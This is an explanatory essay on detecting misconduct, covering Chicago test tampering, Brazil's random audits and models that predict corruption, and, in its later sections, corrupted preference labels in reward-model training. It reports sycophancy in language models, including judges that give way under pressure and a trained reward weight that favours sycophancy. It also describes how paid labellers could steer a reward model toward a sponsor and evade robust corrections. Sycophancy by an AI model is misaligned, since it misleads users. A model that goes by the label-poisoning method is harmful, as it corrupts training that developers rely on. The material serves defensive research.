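A second source isn't always available. When a teacher changes the answers on a child's test sheet, the altered sheet may be the only record of what the child knew. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) combined two signals to look for tampering in the Iowa Test results of Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades.

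One signal was an unusual change in scores. A class whose teacher cheats tends to make a large gain that year, then a small gain or a decline the next, when the artificial boost disappears. The other signal was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many children in a class giving identical answers to the same block of questions, or missing easy questions while doing exceptionally well on the hardest ones. An excellent teacher can also produce large gains, but has no reason to produce identical blocks of answers.

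An invented example shows why combining the two signals works much better than using either alone. Of 1,000 classrooms, 960 are honest and 40 have a teacher who cheats. In honest classrooms, each signal appears by chance 5 percent of the time, independently of the other.

| Signal (invented figures) | Honest classrooms | Cheating classrooms | Share of flagged classrooms that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
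| Unusual scores | 48 | 30 | 38% |
| Suspicious answers | 48 | 30 | 38% |
| Both | 2.4 | 24 | 91% |

An analyst who didn't know which teachers had cheated would still notice that the two signals appear together too often. Each signal appears in 78 classrooms, so about 6 would show both if the signals were unrelated. About 26 do, and cheating is the obvious explanation for the excess. If honest classrooms had some other reason to show both signals, an analyst using this method would accuse innocent teachers.

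Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because a careful cheat can avoid leaving obvious patterns. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. There is no reason for careless marking to vary with incentives, so this is useful evidence of motive across the school system, though not against any particular teacher. A similar check in Connecticut would be to test whether unmatched tickets became more common when troopers had more to gain from them.

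In spring 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, which gave the economists the second source they had lacked and let them test their method. The sample included classes the method had flagged for likely cheating, classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and classes picked at random. The random classes mattered because children may try less hard on a repeat test, which would lower scores everywhere.

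Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the other two groups kept their gains. The method had therefore distinguished cheating from good teaching before anyone saw the new results, which is a much stronger test than fitting a pattern to old data. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* summarises both this experiment and the original study.

The school system fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon. The retest had shown that a class's original scores were too high, but no one could tell from the scores alone who had changed the answers, because administrators also had access to the answer sheets.

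## Brazil's random audits: training a model to find corruption

Brazil has used random selection on a much larger scale than Chicago did in its classroom retest. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending auditors to look for misuse of federal money. Hardly any other country has comparable data on official misconduct, because investigators normally choose whom to investigate.

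### What the lottery provides

About four times a year, the federal comptroller's office drew 50 to 60 municipalities, with a separate lottery for each state. Cities of more than 500,000 people were exempt. Each chosen municipality received 10 to 15 auditors for a couple of weeks. They examined a random selection of the federal transfers it had received over the previous three or four years, and then published a report. One well-known evaluation of the programme covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*

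Economists later turned these reports into labels. Under a narrow definition of corruption, which covers severe irregularities such as fraud, favouritism, illegal procurement and over-invoicing, 42 percent of municipalities were corrupt at their first audit. This definition is close to misconduct as defined here. The figure rises to 76 percent under a broad definition, which mixes in honest error because it also includes irregularities that may only be bad management.

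A hypothetical case shows why the lottery matters. Suppose 40 percent of municipalities are corrupt whichever party runs them, and investigators always find corruption where it exists. Prosecutors investigate 80 percent of the municipalities run by the opposition but only 20 percent of those run by the president's allies. A developer who counts every unprosecuted municipality as clean will label 32 percent of opposition municipalities and 8 percent of allied ones corrupt. A model trained on these labels would rate opposition municipalities as four times as likely to be corrupt. Random audits would find corruption in 40 percent of both groups, apart from chance variation, even if they covered only a few municipalities.

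Most other projects have to use labels of the first kind. The models in *Predicting politicians' misconduct* learned from disciplinary prosecutions of Colombian mayors. MARA, a Brazilian project that gives individual civil servants a corruption score, learned from past convictions. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a 2025 review from a research centre in Norway, reports the criticism that MARA focuses too much on agencies with strong internal oversight, because those are where people get caught.

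### From budgets to predictions

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict the auditors' findings from municipal budgets. The budgets contain 797 items, including spending on farming and transport, property taxes, cash and debts. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees, as did the model that predicted missed court dates in New York. Each training example is one municipality's budget for one year, labelled by whether the audit of that period found narrow corruption.

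In the 2021 working paper, Ash and colleagues report that the model correctly classified about 72 percent of the held-out examples, compared with 58 percent for calling every municipality clean. The model also had a 78 percent chance of ranking a random corrupt example above a random clean one. The published paper's appendix shows that 486 of the 1,734 examples the model flagged as corrupt were clean, and that it missed 993 of the 2,241 corrupt ones.

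A weakness of these tests is that they held out single years instead of whole municipalities. One audit covers several years, so the model could train on a town's 2005 budget and be tested on its 2006 budget, which had the same label. When Ash and colleagues held out whole municipalities, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent and the chance of ranking a pair correctly fell to 63 percent. Those figures are a better guide to how the model would do in a town that nobody has audited.

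Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem (2019), in *What Predicts Corruption?*, also predicted municipal corruption in Brazil, using features such as private business activity, financial development and education. Such features may help an agency decide where to look, but they describe the town more than the conduct of its officials, which budgets reflect more closely.

Ash and colleagues therefore checked whether their predictions follow the same patterns as real corruption. Federal transfers jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds, and an earlier study had used these jumps to find that extra money increased the corruption auditors detected. Predicted corruption also rose with the transfers, even in towns that had never been audited, and by about four-fifths as much as in the original study. A measure built from budgets might rise simply because extra revenue changes the budget. The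 result held when the economists scrambled the transfer figures, but other budget items could also respond to the money.

Where auditors had found corruption, the predicted probability of corruption was 6 percentage points lower a year after the audit and 18 points lower after five years. It did not clearly change where they had found none. Predictions for held-out samples show a similar fall, which matches earlier evidence that audits reduce later corruption.

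A third check compared the model with the text of 2,062 audit reports. The budget items that the model used most tended to appear more often in the reports, but the correlation was only 0.21. An auditor also cannot treat any one item as a warning sign, because an increase in it raises the predicted risk in some towns and lowers it in others.

### Choosing whom to audit

In the period Ash and colleagues studied, the lottery selected about 203 municipalities a year for audit, and auditors found corruption in about 95 of them. Ash and colleagues simulated auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest predicted risk instead, and used the results of real audits to estimate how many would be corrupt.

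| Audit policy (simulation) | Share of audits that find corruption | Compared with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 46.6% | 1 |
| Highest predicted risk | 85.6% | 1.84 times |
| Highest predicted risk within each party | 83.6% | 1.79 times |

Targeting would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits. Alternatively, the agency could find the same number, 95, with 111 audits.

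Targeting by risk alone would audit some parties' mayors more often than others', and the parties audited more might call the system biased. The last row shows Ash and colleagues' solution, which uses the same model but ranks municipalities separately for each party and audits the same share of each list. The result is only about two percentage points lower than with targeting by risk alone, and the difference is not statistically significant. The change would mean fewer audits for two of the five largest parties and more for a third, whose risk the model had somewhat underestimated. Ash and colleagues warn that equal rates across parties could worsen other biases.

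The doubling is probably an overestimate. Ash and colleagues report gains just as large from the model trained with whole municipalities held out, which is surprising given how much less accurate it was. They also acknowledge that a lottery is easy to improve on and that experienced auditors choosing by hand might do better than chance, though politicians could put pressure on them. Since 2016, Brazil has selected some municipalities to audit using a risk score based on earlier audits.

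### When corruption is rare

Flags are fairly reliable in Brazil because corruption is common there. Misconduct may be much rarer in a file of individual decisions, and the same kind of detector would then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of an office's 10,000 decisions are corrupt. A detector catches 90 percent of the corrupt decisions (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of the honest ones (its specificity).

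| 10,000 decisions (invented figures) | Corrupt | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |

Of the flagged decisions, 950 out of 1,400, or 68 percent, are honest. In symbols, with a corruption rate π, sensitivity s and specificity c, the honest share of the flags is

(1 − π)(1 − c) / [(1 − π)(1 − c) + πs]

The Brazilian model is less accurate than this invented detector. If 5 percent of cases were corrupt, 84 percent of the model's flags would be wrong, based on its error rates in the appendix.

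This many false alarms would be intolerable if each one led to an accusation. But deleting every flagged record might seem reasonable to a developer cleaning training data. It removes 14 percent of the data and cuts the corrupt share from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.

Whether deleting the flagged records is worthwhile depends on which honest ones are deleted with them. If the 950 are a random sample of the honest decisions, the model loses little. But detectors flag unusual decisions, and honest decisions can be unusual too. Suppose 2,000 of the honest decisions concern first-time applicants, none of whom pay bribes, and the office approved 1,200 of them. The detector flags 600 of these approvals because approving a firm with no track record looks like a favour. Deleting them leaves 600 approvals and 800 refusals, so the approval rate falls from 60 to 43 percent. A model that outputs the most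 likely decision would now refuse every first-time applicant.

It is safer to use the flags to choose which records a person should check. A reviewer who checked all 1,400 flagged decisions would find 450 corrupt ones and could put the 950 honest ones back. To find as many corrupt decisions by picking at random, the reviewer would need to check about 9,000. The reviewer also needs a reliable way to settle each case, such as an audit, a second database like the one in Connecticut, or the clean reference sets that some developers use for preference data.

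### What the auditors' labels leave out

A random choice of municipalities doesn't guarantee that auditors find everything. They look only at a sample of federal transfers, so they may miss a mayor who steals from local taxes. If d(x) is the chance that auditors detect corruption in a town with budget x, the model learns

P(found | x) = d(x) × P(corrupt | x)

When d is the same everywhere, the model underestimates corruption but still ranks the towns correctly. The ranking fails if some officials hide corruption better than others. Suppose 60 percent of towns are corrupt whether or not they employ a skilled accountant, but auditors detect corruption in 90 percent of the corrupt towns without one and 50 percent of those with one. The model then estimates corruption rates of 54 and 30 percent, and sends more auditors to the towns whose officials are worse at hiding corruption.

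The labels also depend on how researchers read the reports. Ash and colleagues repeated the training with a second team's labels, which cover a somewhat different set of audits and use a different definition of corruption. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of only 0.51.

The bigger problem for a developer who wants to learn from individual decisions is that the model flags whole towns. If a corrupt town makes 1,000 purchasing decisions and 50 of them are corrupt, even a perfect town-level model could not show the developer which 50.

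Ukraine's DOZORRO system, which monitors public purchasing, assesses individual tenders. According to U4, 20 experts reviewed about 3,500 tenders without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names and marked those that looked risky. The system learned from their answers. Its labels are more specific than Brazil's, but they record what experts find suspicious, and the experts could share a mistaken idea of what corruption looks like.

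### Why some audits must stay random

If mayors learn that certain budget patterns trigger audits, they can move the money to other items. Ash and colleagues expect a model trained on old budgets to make errors that favour the savvier mayors, and mayors of towns with low scores might steal more because they feel safe. Ash and colleagues therefore regard the simulated gains as an upper limit on how much corruption targeted audits would deter in the long run.

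Publishing the model would discourage corrupt spending that officials can't easily disguise, but it would help them disguise the rest. Keeping the model secret would slow that disguising but create a new opportunity for self-dealing, because, as U4 points out, an official who knows what triggers a flag could sell that knowledge. DOZORRO's designers avoided a fixed list of warning signs partly for this reason.

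Retraining on new audits can help the model keep up, but not if the agency audits only the towns the model scores highest. The agency would then get no new labels from low-scoring towns, and the model's own scores would bring back the selective labels problem. Suppose officials in 30 percent of low-scoring towns adopt a new fraud that leaves the usual budget items untouched. Auditing only high-scoring towns would find none of these cases. If the agency also audited 50 low-scoring towns at random, it could expect to find about 15 cases, assuming auditors recognise the fraud, and could then retrain the model on them.

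Random audits also let an analyst correct for the targeting. If a town had probability p of being audited, its result can be weighted by 1/p, so a town with a 2 percent chance represents 50 similar towns. Weighting cannot correct for towns that had no chance of an audit. Giving every town some chance of an audit also deters corruption, since no mayor can be certain of escaping. Ash and colleagues recommend mixing random and targeted audits, but say that finding the best proportions would require more evidence on how much each kind deters.

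### Is a model disinterested?

Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, set out the case for giving such work to machines. Where corruption is widespread, the people meant to fight it are often corrupt themselves. Police drop investigations for bribes, and prosecutors choose cases for political reasons. Algorithms, by contrast, "pursue no self-serving interests" and don't get tired or hurried. Köbis and colleagues see algorithms as a possible way out of what they call the corruption trap.

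The argument is right that nobody can bribe a budget classifier to overlook a particular town, but a model with no interests of its own can still reproduce those of the people who produced its labels. If prosecutors take money to leave certain officials alone, a model trained on their cases will consistently rate those officials as low-risk. Köbis and colleagues write that training on convictions works when authorities punish corruption impartially, but that political agendas often influence who is investigated and convicted. They cite MARA as an example. Brazil's lottery avoids this bias, though it still depends on honest auditors.

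They also warn that a government controlling such a system could use it against its opponents. China's "Zero Trust" project combined data from 150 protected databases, including officials' bank statements and property transfers, to estimate the probability that an official was corrupt. Köbis and colleagues are more hopeful about citizens and journalists using AI to monitor officials, but such groups often lack the necessary data.

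The evidence U4 collected in 2025 suggests that detection is often useful but acting on it is harder. Alice, a Brazilian system that scans public tenders for risks, helped suspend or cancel purchases worth more than R$9.7 billion (about $1.75 billion) between 2019 and 2022, but its auditors had too few staff to check all the alerts. U4's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* reports that investigators in Peru doubled the rate at which they could refer suspicious transactions to prosecutors. Neither figure shows how many alerts were correct, and unlike Brazil's lottery, neither system provides a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

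The same brief argues that no anti-corruption technology will succeed if the people responsible for using it benefit from corruption.

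## Reward models trained on wrong preference labels

Brazil's auditors could check a town's accounts for missing money. The comparisons used to train a reward model have no such records to check them against, and often nobody reviews the labellers' choices. How many of those choices can be wrong before the model gets worse, and would its developers notice?

Wu (2026) studied both questions in *Aligning to Illusions* by deliberately swapping labels. Some swaps were random and others were targeted, but nobody gained from them, so the experiments did not test self-dealing.

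### Swaps that labellers missed

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. On four of these trials per person, Wu secretly showed the other answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

The participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed a worse answer in its place, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But only 21 percent of the justifications drew on the swapped answer like this. Another 34.5 percent gave reasons that fitted the original choice, so some people may have remembered their real preference without objecting to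 what the page showed.

These people were honest, but the result matters for misconduct because asking labellers to confirm their own past choices might catch few of the changes if someone altered the labels afterwards. Real platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which could make a swap easier to notice.

Language models make different mistakes when they act as judges. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine of them accepted this no more than 1.5 percent of the time. When told instead that the rejected answer was much better and asked to reconsider, the typical model gave in on 91 percent of trials.

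### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

For the main experiment, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels at random. Wu then trained reward models on the result, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels had not been swapped.

The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In the smaller model it fell by half when 16.3 percent of the labels were swapped, and in the larger one when 32.6 percent were. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, changed much less, and it is the measure most developers watch. The figures below are for the smaller model.

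| Labels swapped at random | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair when 10 or 20 percent of the labels are swapped but not at 50 percent, where the model does no better than chance. The last column shows changes that accuracy doesn't reflect. At 10 percent, about 6.1 percent of the test pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2 percent went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only by the difference.

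The two measures diverge because random swaps shrink the better answer's lead but, as with any random errors below one half, don't reverse it.

The percentages probably understate how many labels were wrong. The dataset's researchers agreed with its labellers only about 63 percent of the time, and Wu estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the labels were noise before any were swapped. Tolerance for wrong labels also varies between models in other kinds of training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching answer labels and found that some models got worse once half the labels were wrong.

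A weak reward model matters because developers use its scores to choose answers or train on them. In a best-of-N test, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests, took the answer that each reward model scored highest, and graded it with the clean reward model. Choosing with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335 points. The model trained with 50 percent of its labels swapped raised it by almost nothing, so a random pick would have done about as well.

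The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from. This happens with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of four, but a developer who saw only those scores would think the selection was working. A weakness of the test is that the clean model graded its own choices and no people rated them.

### Close calls and clear ones

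Random swaps do the least damage. Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels in two targeted ways. Swapping the pairs with the largest reward margins left most of the signal intact, and the smaller model ranked 23 percent of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and raised that figure to 40 percent, almost as bad as swapping half of all labels at random.

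This may not hold for other tasks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. In one test, they reversed the labels on the clearest pairs. With a quarter of the labels reversed this way, the three robots achieved only 8 to 21 percent of the reward they would have with a correct reward function. So clear mistakes can be very damaging too, at least when a small reward model guides a robot's whole training.

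Real misconduct could resemble either pattern. A labeller who takes money and wants to avoid notice would probably cheat on close calls, where a reviewer can't easily say the choice was wrong. But a labeller whom a company pays to favour its product would do so in close and clear cases alike.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 400 of them one answer recommends a sponsor's product. Honest labellers choose that answer 30 percent of the time, but half of the 400 comparisons go to labellers paid by the sponsor, who always choose it. The dataset then records the sponsor's answer as preferred in 65 percent of the 400 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them ranks that answer first.

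In this example, 140 labels are wrong, or 1.4 percent of the total. That is less than a tenth of the share that halved the smaller model's margin in Wu's experiment. On a clean test set, accuracy on the sponsor's pairs would fall from 70 to 30 percent, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 points. If the test labels came from the same labellers, the corrupted model would score better than a model trained on honest labels, because it would match the test labels on 65 percent of the sponsor's pairs instead of 35 percent.

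### Corrections from 2024

#### A known error rate

Several correction methods adjust the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary loss when the label says that A beat B. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the corrected loss is

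[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction removes what the flipped labels add to the loss. Suppose A is better, the model gives A an 80 percent chance of winning, and 20 percent of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2). The ordinary loss is 0.223 for a correct label and 1.609 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.239 for a correct label and 2.072 for a flipped one. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the corrected loss averages 0.223, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

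The correction makes the estimate less precise. The bound on the model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that are flipped. To get the same bound, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons if 20 percent of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many if 40 percent are. The theory assumes that the developer knows ε and that it is the same for every comparison. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data left out of training.

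#### An error term for every label

Bukharin and colleagues don't need to know the error rate. They add an error term δᵢ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison i, so the probability of the recorded choice depends on the chosen answer's lead in score plus δᵢ. A large δᵢ lets the model treat a label as a mistake instead of bending its scores to fit. Training charges a penalty λ for each unit of δᵢ, so most of the terms should stay at zero. The best value for each label is

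δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − lead, 0)

If λ is 0.2, the logarithm is 1.39. A label that agrees with the model's scores by 2.2 points gets no error term. A label that contradicts them by one point gets a term of 2.39, which reduces its influence on the scores from 0.73 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore caps the influence of any one label.

Their theorem allows the errors to be deliberate but requires them to be rare. The bound on the error in the learned rewards includes a term proportional to the share of wrong labels. As the dataset grows, this term disappears only if wrong labels accumulate more slowly than comparisons do, as they would with a hundred wrong labels in 10,000 and a thousand in a million. If a sponsor keeps buying 1.4 percent of the labels, the term does not shrink.

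In the robot experiments, the method beat ordinary training in nearly every test, including those where the labels were wrong on close pairs or the simulated labeller gave too much weight to the end of a movement. It helped less with the most damaging errors. When a quarter of labels were reversed on the clearest pairs, robots trained the ordinary way got 8–21 percent of the achievable reward, and those trained with the method got 16–26 percent.

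Bukharin and colleagues also ran the method on real comparisons without adding errors to the labels. It gave error terms to 1.2 percent of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 10.8 percent in a summarisation dataset. The language model Claude 3's choices matched these labels less often than the rest, which suggests that many were mistakes. Nobody established why the labellers had made them.

#### Dropping the worst-explained labels

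*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a simpler approach called trimming. The learner assumes that a share ε of the comparisons is bad and chooses which ones to leave out while searching for the rewards that best explain the rest.

#### What they do to the sponsor's labels

All of these methods depend on wrong labels looking unusual compared with correct ones. But among the sponsor's 400 comparisons, the paid labels are part of the majority. The table shows the result each method would give for those comparisons if the model could fit them separately from the rest.

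| Method (invented figures) | Estimated preference for the sponsor's answer |
|---|---|
| Honest labellers only | 30% |
| No correction | 65% |
| Known-rate loss, with the overall error rate of 1.4% | 65.4% |
| Known-rate loss, with these comparisons' own error rate of 35% | 100% |
| Error term for each label, λ = 0.2 | 89% |
| Trimming the worst-explained 35% | 100% |

Every correction makes the result worse. The known-rate loss assumes that random errors have pulled the preference towards one half, so it pushes the estimate further from one half, in the sponsor's favour. Giving it the exact error rate makes this much worse, because the real errors all go in one direction. The other two methods treat the minority as mistaken. With λ at 0.2, the error terms flag all 140 honest labels against the sponsor and none of the 140 false ones. The honest care-home inspectors were treated as mistaken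 in the same way when three of the five took money.

### Successors that let the error rate vary

More recent methods mostly drop the assumption that one error rate fits every comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a flipped label for each comparison from features of the text, alternating between updating these estimates and training the language model. *RE-PO* (2025) gives each label a confidence and reduces the influence of doubtful ones. In one example, the task was to output only a category number. The answer marked as better gave the right number but added a long run of irrelevant text, and RE-PO gave this label a confidence of 3.7 percent.

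*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) comes closer to the pattern of misconduct, because it lets the flip rate depend on both the case and the direction of the error. This could solve the sponsor problem if the developer knew the flip rate in each direction. For example, if half of the labels against the sponsor's answer had been flipped and none of the labels for it, the correction would give (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 30 percent, which is the honest rate. But the developer would have to learn those two rates from somewhere. According to the paper, the clean preferences are usually unknown, so its weighting function includes a general starting guess.

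The measured gains over older methods can be small. In simulations with random label flips, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the distance between the learned and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. At a flip rate of 20 percent, its method had an error of 0.285, against 0.289 for an older method that assumes a single flip rate. At 40 percent, the errors were 0.612 and 0.634. A standard noise correction also added little in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). On a dataset of safety judgments with artificially flipped labels, the reward model explained 66.8 percent of the variation in the true scores with the correction and 64.2 percent without it.

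### Guarantees against any pattern of errors

Some theorists make no assumption about which labels are wrong or why. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) suppose that an attacker sees the whole dataset and changes any share ε of it, up to one half. If the clean data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the loss from corruption grows roughly in proportion to ε. If the clean data cover only the best joint strategy and each agent's departures from it, the loss grows with √ε, so reducing the corrupted share from 4 percent to 1 percent would only halve the loss.

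*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that collects comparisons one at a time while an adversary flips the labels on at most C of them. The method gives less weight to comparisons about behaviour it has little data on, where a single false label could do the most harm. It sets the weight before seeing the label, so the adversary can't influence the weight through that label. The bound on the damage from false labels grows in proportion to C. The bound is also larger if the developer cares mainly about rare bad outcomes, and is 20 times as large for the worst 5 percent of cases as for the average case.

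In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove or down-weight the K comparisons with the greatest impact on a language model's training. They prove limits on how far any K flipped labels can distort the training signal, and they count the harm from removing honest labels separately from the harm from the flipped labels that remain.

These guarantees cover bribed labels because the proofs don't depend on why a label is wrong, but they hold only if the number of wrong labels is limited. Both Nika et al. and Ni and Lai also assume that rewards are a linear function of known features, which is a strong simplification when the rewards are for a chatbot's answers.

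The larger problem is that the guarantee limits the damage but doesn't identify the honest preference. As with the permit office's approvals, a 65 percent preference could be honest or partly paid for, and the records would look the same. Any valid guarantee must therefore allow for an error as large as the one the sponsor introduced. This error may look small when averaged over the whole dataset, but all of it benefits the sponsor.

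### Clean reference sets

A clean reference set, with labels known to be right, supplies the missing information, as Chicago's supervised retest did for the altered test answers.

Wu found that corruption in preference labels is clearly detectable when there is something clean to compare against. A test that used five training runs at each level of corruption detected it even when only 10 percent of the labels were swapped. Comparing one corrupted model with one clean model detected 10 percent swaps in 64 percent of attempts, and swaps of 20 percent or more every time. But developers usually train one reward model on the only labels they have, so they have no clean model for comparison. Wu also describes accidental corruption in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered a scoring bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it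 changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

A reference set needs enough comparisons of the kind where the misconduct occurs. Suppose a developer has trusted people relabel 500 of the 10,000 comparisons, chosen at random. About 7 of the sponsor's false labels would be among them. If trusted people and ordinary labellers agree 63 percent of the time, as in Anthropic's dataset, about 185 labels would differ even without misconduct, and that number would vary by about 10 by chance. The total number of disagreements therefore couldn't show whether the sponsor had falsified labels.

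The 500 would also include about 20 of the sponsor's comparisons. Trusted people would choose the sponsor's answer in about 6 of them, while the original labels would mark it as preferred in about 13. A developer could notice that gap, but only by thinking to check this product. A developer who checked hundreds of products would find several gaps this large by chance, and would need to relabel more comparisons for each suspect product.

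*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares cheaper, automatic ways of finding wrong labels. One uses a language model to score both answers and flags the label if the rejected answer scores higher. Another combines the votes of six publicly available reward models. A third trains eight reward models on the suspect dataset itself and flags the labels that fit their scores least well. This third method would fail on the sponsor's labels, because all eight models would learn the same favouritism and the honest labels would be flagged instead. The first two methods are more like checking against Connecticut's court records, because they use an independent second source, unless their models' own training data favoured the same product.

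### Rubrics instead of hidden features

Another remedy restricts what a model can learn from the labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested it in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. To simulate shared bias, they then added points to men's scores and subtracted points from women's before training.

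An ordinary model turned the applications into about 1,000 numbers with no readable meaning. The applicant's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from these numbers, although the team had left out any explicit field for it. With an average of 2.5 points added for men and subtracted for women, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants by predicted score. Removing names and pronouns didn't solve the problem because a model could still predict gender fairly well from the rest.

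Isley and colleagues instead had a language model score each application on 396 criteria that the admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. A model trained on these scores showed practically no gender bias, even when the labels were most distorted, and selected better applicants than the ordinary model.

The quality of the selected class fell when the researchers distorted the labels in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, and it fell further as this undeserved advantage grew. Degree subject was one of the criteria, so the model could learn the advantage directly. This test is the closest to misconduct that depends on a recorded feature, although the distortion was again artificial.

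In September 2026 several of the same researchers applied the idea to chatbots. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave into 329 separately scored items, and used 89 of them. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores, with weights fitted to preferences language models expressed. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on the highest-reward answers.

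One experiment introduced a gender bias into the preference labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the non-stereotypical preferences into stereotypical ones. With ordinary reward models, the trained chatbots picked up the bias and recommended more stereotypical jobs. They also recommended more stereotypical films, although films were not in the training data. With the rubric, recommendations changed little. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender a recommendation favoured.

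Some of the rubric's advantage may have come from additional clean data. The researchers fitted the rubric weights to 200 biased pairs together with unaltered rankings from three other tasks, but trained the ordinary reward models on 400 biased pairs alone.

A separate experiment tried to correct a bias that was already visible. For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, was positive, even though Anthropic's document discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues changed the reward to penalize changing a judgment to suit, or to defy, the user's stated opinion. In all three trained models, the penalty substantially reduced how much ratings of the same text differed depending on whether the user liked or disliked it. Some difference remained, partly because the language models scoring sycophancy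 made mistakes.

A rubric would help most with the sponsor's labels if none of its items separated the sponsor's answers from others. If those answers tended to name specific products and prices, the fitted weight on giving specific recommendations would rise, as the weight on certain degrees could in the admissions test. An auditor could at least see that weight and ask about it. But a high value for specific recommendations is easy to defend, and the auditor couldn't tell from the weight alone that anyone had paid for it.

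## Labellers who answer falsely to steer the model

Robust training losses are designed to handle wrong labels, but they don't account for why labellers supply them. A labeller may want the finished model to favour, for example, their politics or their employer's product, and may choose labels for their effect on training. Economists call this strategic voting, which means giving an answer that isn't your real opinion in order to get a result you prefer.

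Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 but suspects the other two will each give it a 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, while a false 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to what this person wants. If the developer uses the median (the middle rating) instead, the false 0 has no effect, because the median is 6 either way.

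### Mean and median

Suppose five labellers rate how strongly a chatbot should recommend a certain brand, and their honest ratings are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The labeller whose honest rating is 8 considers exaggerating.

| Report from the labeller who wants 8 (invented figures) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 4.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 25, if the scale has no upper limit | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

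With an unlimited scale and a good guess about the others' ratings, this labeller can move the mean to exactly 8. They can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which pushes it further from 8. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better result by lying, as long as each labeller only wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

The median gives less protection against extra accounts. If the labeller who reported 8 opens two more accounts and reports 8 from each, the median rises from 4 to 6.

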